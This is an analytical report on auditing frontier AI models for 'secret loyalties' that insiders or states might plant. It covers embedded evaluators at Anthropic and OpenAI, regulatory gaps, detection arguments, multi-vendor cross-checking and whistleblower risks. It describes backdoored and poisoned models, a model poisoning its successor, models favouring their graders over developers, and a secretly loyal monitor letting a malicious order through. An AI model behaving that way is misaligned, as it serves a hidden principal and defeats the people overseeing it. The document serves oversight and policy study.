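Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, partly because a misaligned model might try to poison its successor long before either is released. A secretly loyal model could do the same. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this.

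Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in giving outside evaluators access. In October it gave six people from METR company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public, but it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, the only nonpublic evidence it had was documents, written answers and interviews that the company provided.

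METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The first two restrictions could matter in a loyalty audit. Sampling real conversations would get round the problem of models that recognise tests, but METR can't do that without customer data. If the company's lawyers investigated whether an executive had tampered with a model, their findings would usually be privileged.

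Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports and needs approval to publish. Anthropic will pay Faculty, which is owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test models and safeguards. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

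On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire (a company that studies models' internals) and the non-profit Transluce. Depending on their task, assessors may receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk with researchers, according to an OpenAI list that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That is close to what Casper and his co-authors asked for. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they don't meet Altman's pledge.

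Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which OpenAI approves the evaluators' staff, decides whether to grant any further access and may request redactions. Transluce says this is not "employee-like" access. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those models help to build their successors, so a secret loyalty in them could do the most damage. A complete version of the report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above the executives will see it.

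Access to employees is the weakest part. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team may talk freely only to pre-approved staff. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet.

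Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently, though they can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. This is a nuisance for ordinary safety questions, but when an engineer suspects an executive, it means the company learns of the suspicion before the auditor has heard the details.

An evaluator could carry a company's legitimate secrets to a rival, but some protections against this would also help a guilty insider. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion in October included having laboratory employees observe the evaluators at work. An observer would learn which principals the evaluators were testing.

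### Whether the rules cover inserted loyalties

The evaluators' announced projects mostly concern misbehaviour that models develop by accident, and the laws leave companies to choose which dangers they describe.

| Arrangement | Subject | Would it cover an inserted loyalty? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | It could, if METR chose to look |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | Only if the loyalty showed in that run or set off the monitors |
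| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions | The closest match |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Indirectly, through deception |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internals during training | Possibly, by chance |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Capabilities, and whether systems follow human intentions and values | Possibly, but companies choose the auditor |
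| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Companies' own plans for catastrophic risk | Only if the company's plan includes it |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | Whether a company follows its plan | Only if the company's plan includes it |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risks of general-purpose models | Plausibly, if the harm is large enough |

Apollo Research's work comes closest because it examines training as well as the finished model. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will investigate whether models try to subvert the alignment of their successors, which a loyal model would do to pass its loyalty on. However, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines scheming as models covertly subverting their developers "in pursuit of unintended goals". If a chief executive planted the goal, somebody at the developer intended it, and records of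 approved training changes might make it look legitimate.

In a related experiment, Apollo and OpenAI found that models could increasingly favour their graders' preferences over those stated by OpenAI's leadership as reinforcement learning went on. An evaluator could adapt that comparison to measure favouritism towards one executive, using other executives as matched controls.

The voluntary White House accord has a similar gap. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, signed it. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and values, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A model secretly loyal to one person would still be following a human's intentions, so the auditor would have to ask whose intentions count.

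State laws require little of the companies. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* explains that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but set no minimum standard. In California, the risk reports go privately to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, where a single science adviser reviews them. The Illinois audits will check whether a company follows its plan, but not whether the plan is any good. An executive who didn't want anyone to look for secret loyalties could leave them out of the plan, and the company would still pass the audit.

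The EU has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do it, and can fine a company that refuses access. A loyalty aimed at seizing power would fit the Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes serious harm to public security and to society as a whole. But the rules for general-purpose models apply once a company puts a model on the European market, so they would be hard to use against one that never leaves the laboratory.

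### What the companies' own rules forbid

The companies' documents on how models should behave are more relevant to loyalties than their safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds. Claude's Constitution directs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec barred its models from pursuing objectives beyond those their instructions imply.

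Rules like these could protect against an attacker who relies on AI models to do the research, because a model that follows them should refuse to plant a loyalty in its successor. But companies also keep "helpful-only" versions for testing, which lack the usual safeguards, and an executive could probably get access to one. The rules are also not proof that a company trained its model to follow them.

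Banerjee and Aarne wrote in early 2026 that AI integrity "receives insufficient attention from both government and industry". RAND, a research organisation, had published a detailed framework for protecting model weights from theft, but nobody had written an equivalent for tampering. They want the US standards institute, NIST, to produce one. They also propose exercises in which intelligence agencies test the companies' security while private specialists try to poison frontier models. If staff didn't know when an exercise was happening, it would measure how often a real company notices tampering. Experiments on small test models can't measure that.

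### Banerjee's other reasons for optimism

Banerjee thinks secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, partly because there are few possible principals. His four other reasons are good ones if the threat is a lone engineer, but less reliable if it is a chief executive, a state with agents in several companies, or a company far ahead of its rivals.

A method for planting loyalties might also provide a way to detect them. Defenders could run the method themselves, study the marks it leaves and look for them in real models. They can't do this for accidental misalignment, because there is no planting method to copy. The attacker will also want to confirm that the loyalty took hold, so some test for it must exist. Banerjee calls this a weak claim about what is possible, not what is likely.

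The argument also assumes that the defenders are at least as capable as the attacker and have as much computing power, but a chief executive can decide how much computing power his auditors get. The attacker's own test doesn't help much either, because he has the principal's name and the activation condition. The loyalties Lamerton and Roger studied were fairly easy to bring out with both, but almost invisible without the name. The argument works better against a state that has infiltrated several companies, since marks found in one company's model could expose the others. Rivals would have to share what they find, and Banerjee and Aarne suggest a centre for this under the Department of Homeland Security. If one company is far ahead, outsiders may be unable to reproduce its methods.

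Banerjee's second reason is that a company can monitor the orders its people give to automated researchers. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review at most about 0.0001% of agent activity. There must be far fewer human orders than agent actions, so the orders should be easier to monitor.

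The people reading the logged instructions work for the company. An order to make the model defer to the company's leadership in a crisis could be a reasonable safety policy or the start of a coup, and a junior employee would have to accuse the chief executive on the basis of that order. Foreign operatives could also do some of the work outside the company, where it wouldn't be logged. If AI monitors read the instructions first, as they already do with AI agents' transcripts, a monitor that is itself secretly loyal could let the order through.

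A third reason is that secret loyalties should differ between companies, so their models can check one another. A hard technical problem might misalign every company's models in the same way, but a secret loyalty exists only where a particular attacker succeeded.

Finally, Banerjee argues that an attacker who gets caught can't easily try again. The company can fire them, other companies can refuse to hire them, and prosecutors may investigate. The company can then retrain the model with more confidence than it could after finding accidental misalignment, which may recur. He concedes that this is less true of states, which can send someone else.

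If the suspect is the chief executive, someone must have the power to remove him. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. That dispute did not involve planted loyalties, but a board that accused a popular leader on the basis of statistics about a model's activations could expect similar resistance. If the suspect controls the company, the board may not be able to dismiss him.

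### Buying from several vendors

A government or large company can apply Banerjee's third argument without anyone's permission by buying models from competing vendors. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three vendors' models has a 5% chance of carrying a secret loyalty, and that these chances are independent. Buying all three instead of one raises the chance of using at least one compromised model from 5% to 14%. But the chance that two or more are compromised is only 0.7%, and otherwise the honest models can outvote a compromised one.

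A 2% chance that a single state has infiltrated all three companies would raise the chance that secretly loyal models are in the majority from 0.7% to about 2.7%. A fourth vendor would hardly help if the state had infiltrated it too. A vendor from a country outside that state's reach might help, although its model could reflect that country's biases.

For a vote to work, the models must also do the same task, and the loyalty must show in the result. If they rank bids for a contract, people can investigate cases where one model disagrees. Honest models disagree often, so an occasional difference means little, and the buyer has to check whether one model's disagreements keep benefiting the same party. Loyalty is harder to detect in software. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a poisoned coding model whose security flaws stay within the normal rate for AI-written code, so a reviewing model wouldn't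 find an unusual number of them.

In their scenario, the government has to rewrite years of software because nobody can tell which code is sound. A second vendor would help even if it never caught anything, because the agency would have less code to replace and a working alternative in the meantime.

Cross-checking breaks down if one company pulls far ahead, as Banerjee expects, since weaker models may not be able to follow what the leading one is doing. Pistillo and colleagues also quote frontier companies' expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". Buyers would then have to choose between the best model and one that others can check.

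### Employees who speak up

Employees may notice things that no outside audit would, such as an unexplained dataset or an instruction to skip a review, but reporting them is risky. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its policies on sensitive company information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about the company searching their phones. OpenAI disputes his account. Whoever is right, an employee who read about the case would hesitate to take a suspicion to an evaluator.

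SB 53 gives some protection against retaliation, mainly to staff who manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It protects reports of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who saw a few odd training examples that favoured a senator would find it hard to show that they could lead to harm on that scale.

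As AI systems take over more of a laboratory's work, fewer people will be able to notice a secret loyalty. In November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday.

### When the accusation is political

Suppose an evaluator reports, six weeks before an election, that a widely used model favours one candidate. The company calls it a quirk of training, the candidate calls it a smear, and his opponent demands a ban. Everyone with the expertise to judge the finding probably has some stake in the answer.

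The company's board could investigate, but confirming a secret loyalty might destroy the company. Rival laboratories have the skills but would profit if the audit found one. A government agency answers to an administration that might include the accuser or the person the model is suspected of serving. CAISI, the federal centre that tested DeepSeek's models, would be an obvious choice for the technical work, but half the country might not believe its conclusion about a sitting president.

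A court has an advantage over all of these because it can order a company to hand over records and make executives testify under oath. A case against OpenAI may provide some experience of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". The incidents involved misbehaving agents rather than planted loyalties, but a judge may have to decide how much of OpenAI's internal evidence the other side can see. Lawsuits are slow, though, and the attorney general is an elected politician too.

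Evaluators could make a finding harder to dismiss by writing down, before testing, which principals they will test, which controls they will use and what difference will count as favouritism, then publishing a hash of the document. The hash would later help them show that they had not changed the plan to fit the result. The company would also have to deposit the exact checkpoint with an independent custodian, since it might otherwise replace the model before anyone could repeat the test.

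Experts chosen by the accused could then run the same test on the deposited checkpoint. If they got the same result, the two sides would agree that the model favours the candidate, but they would still have to find out who, if anyone, had made it do so.
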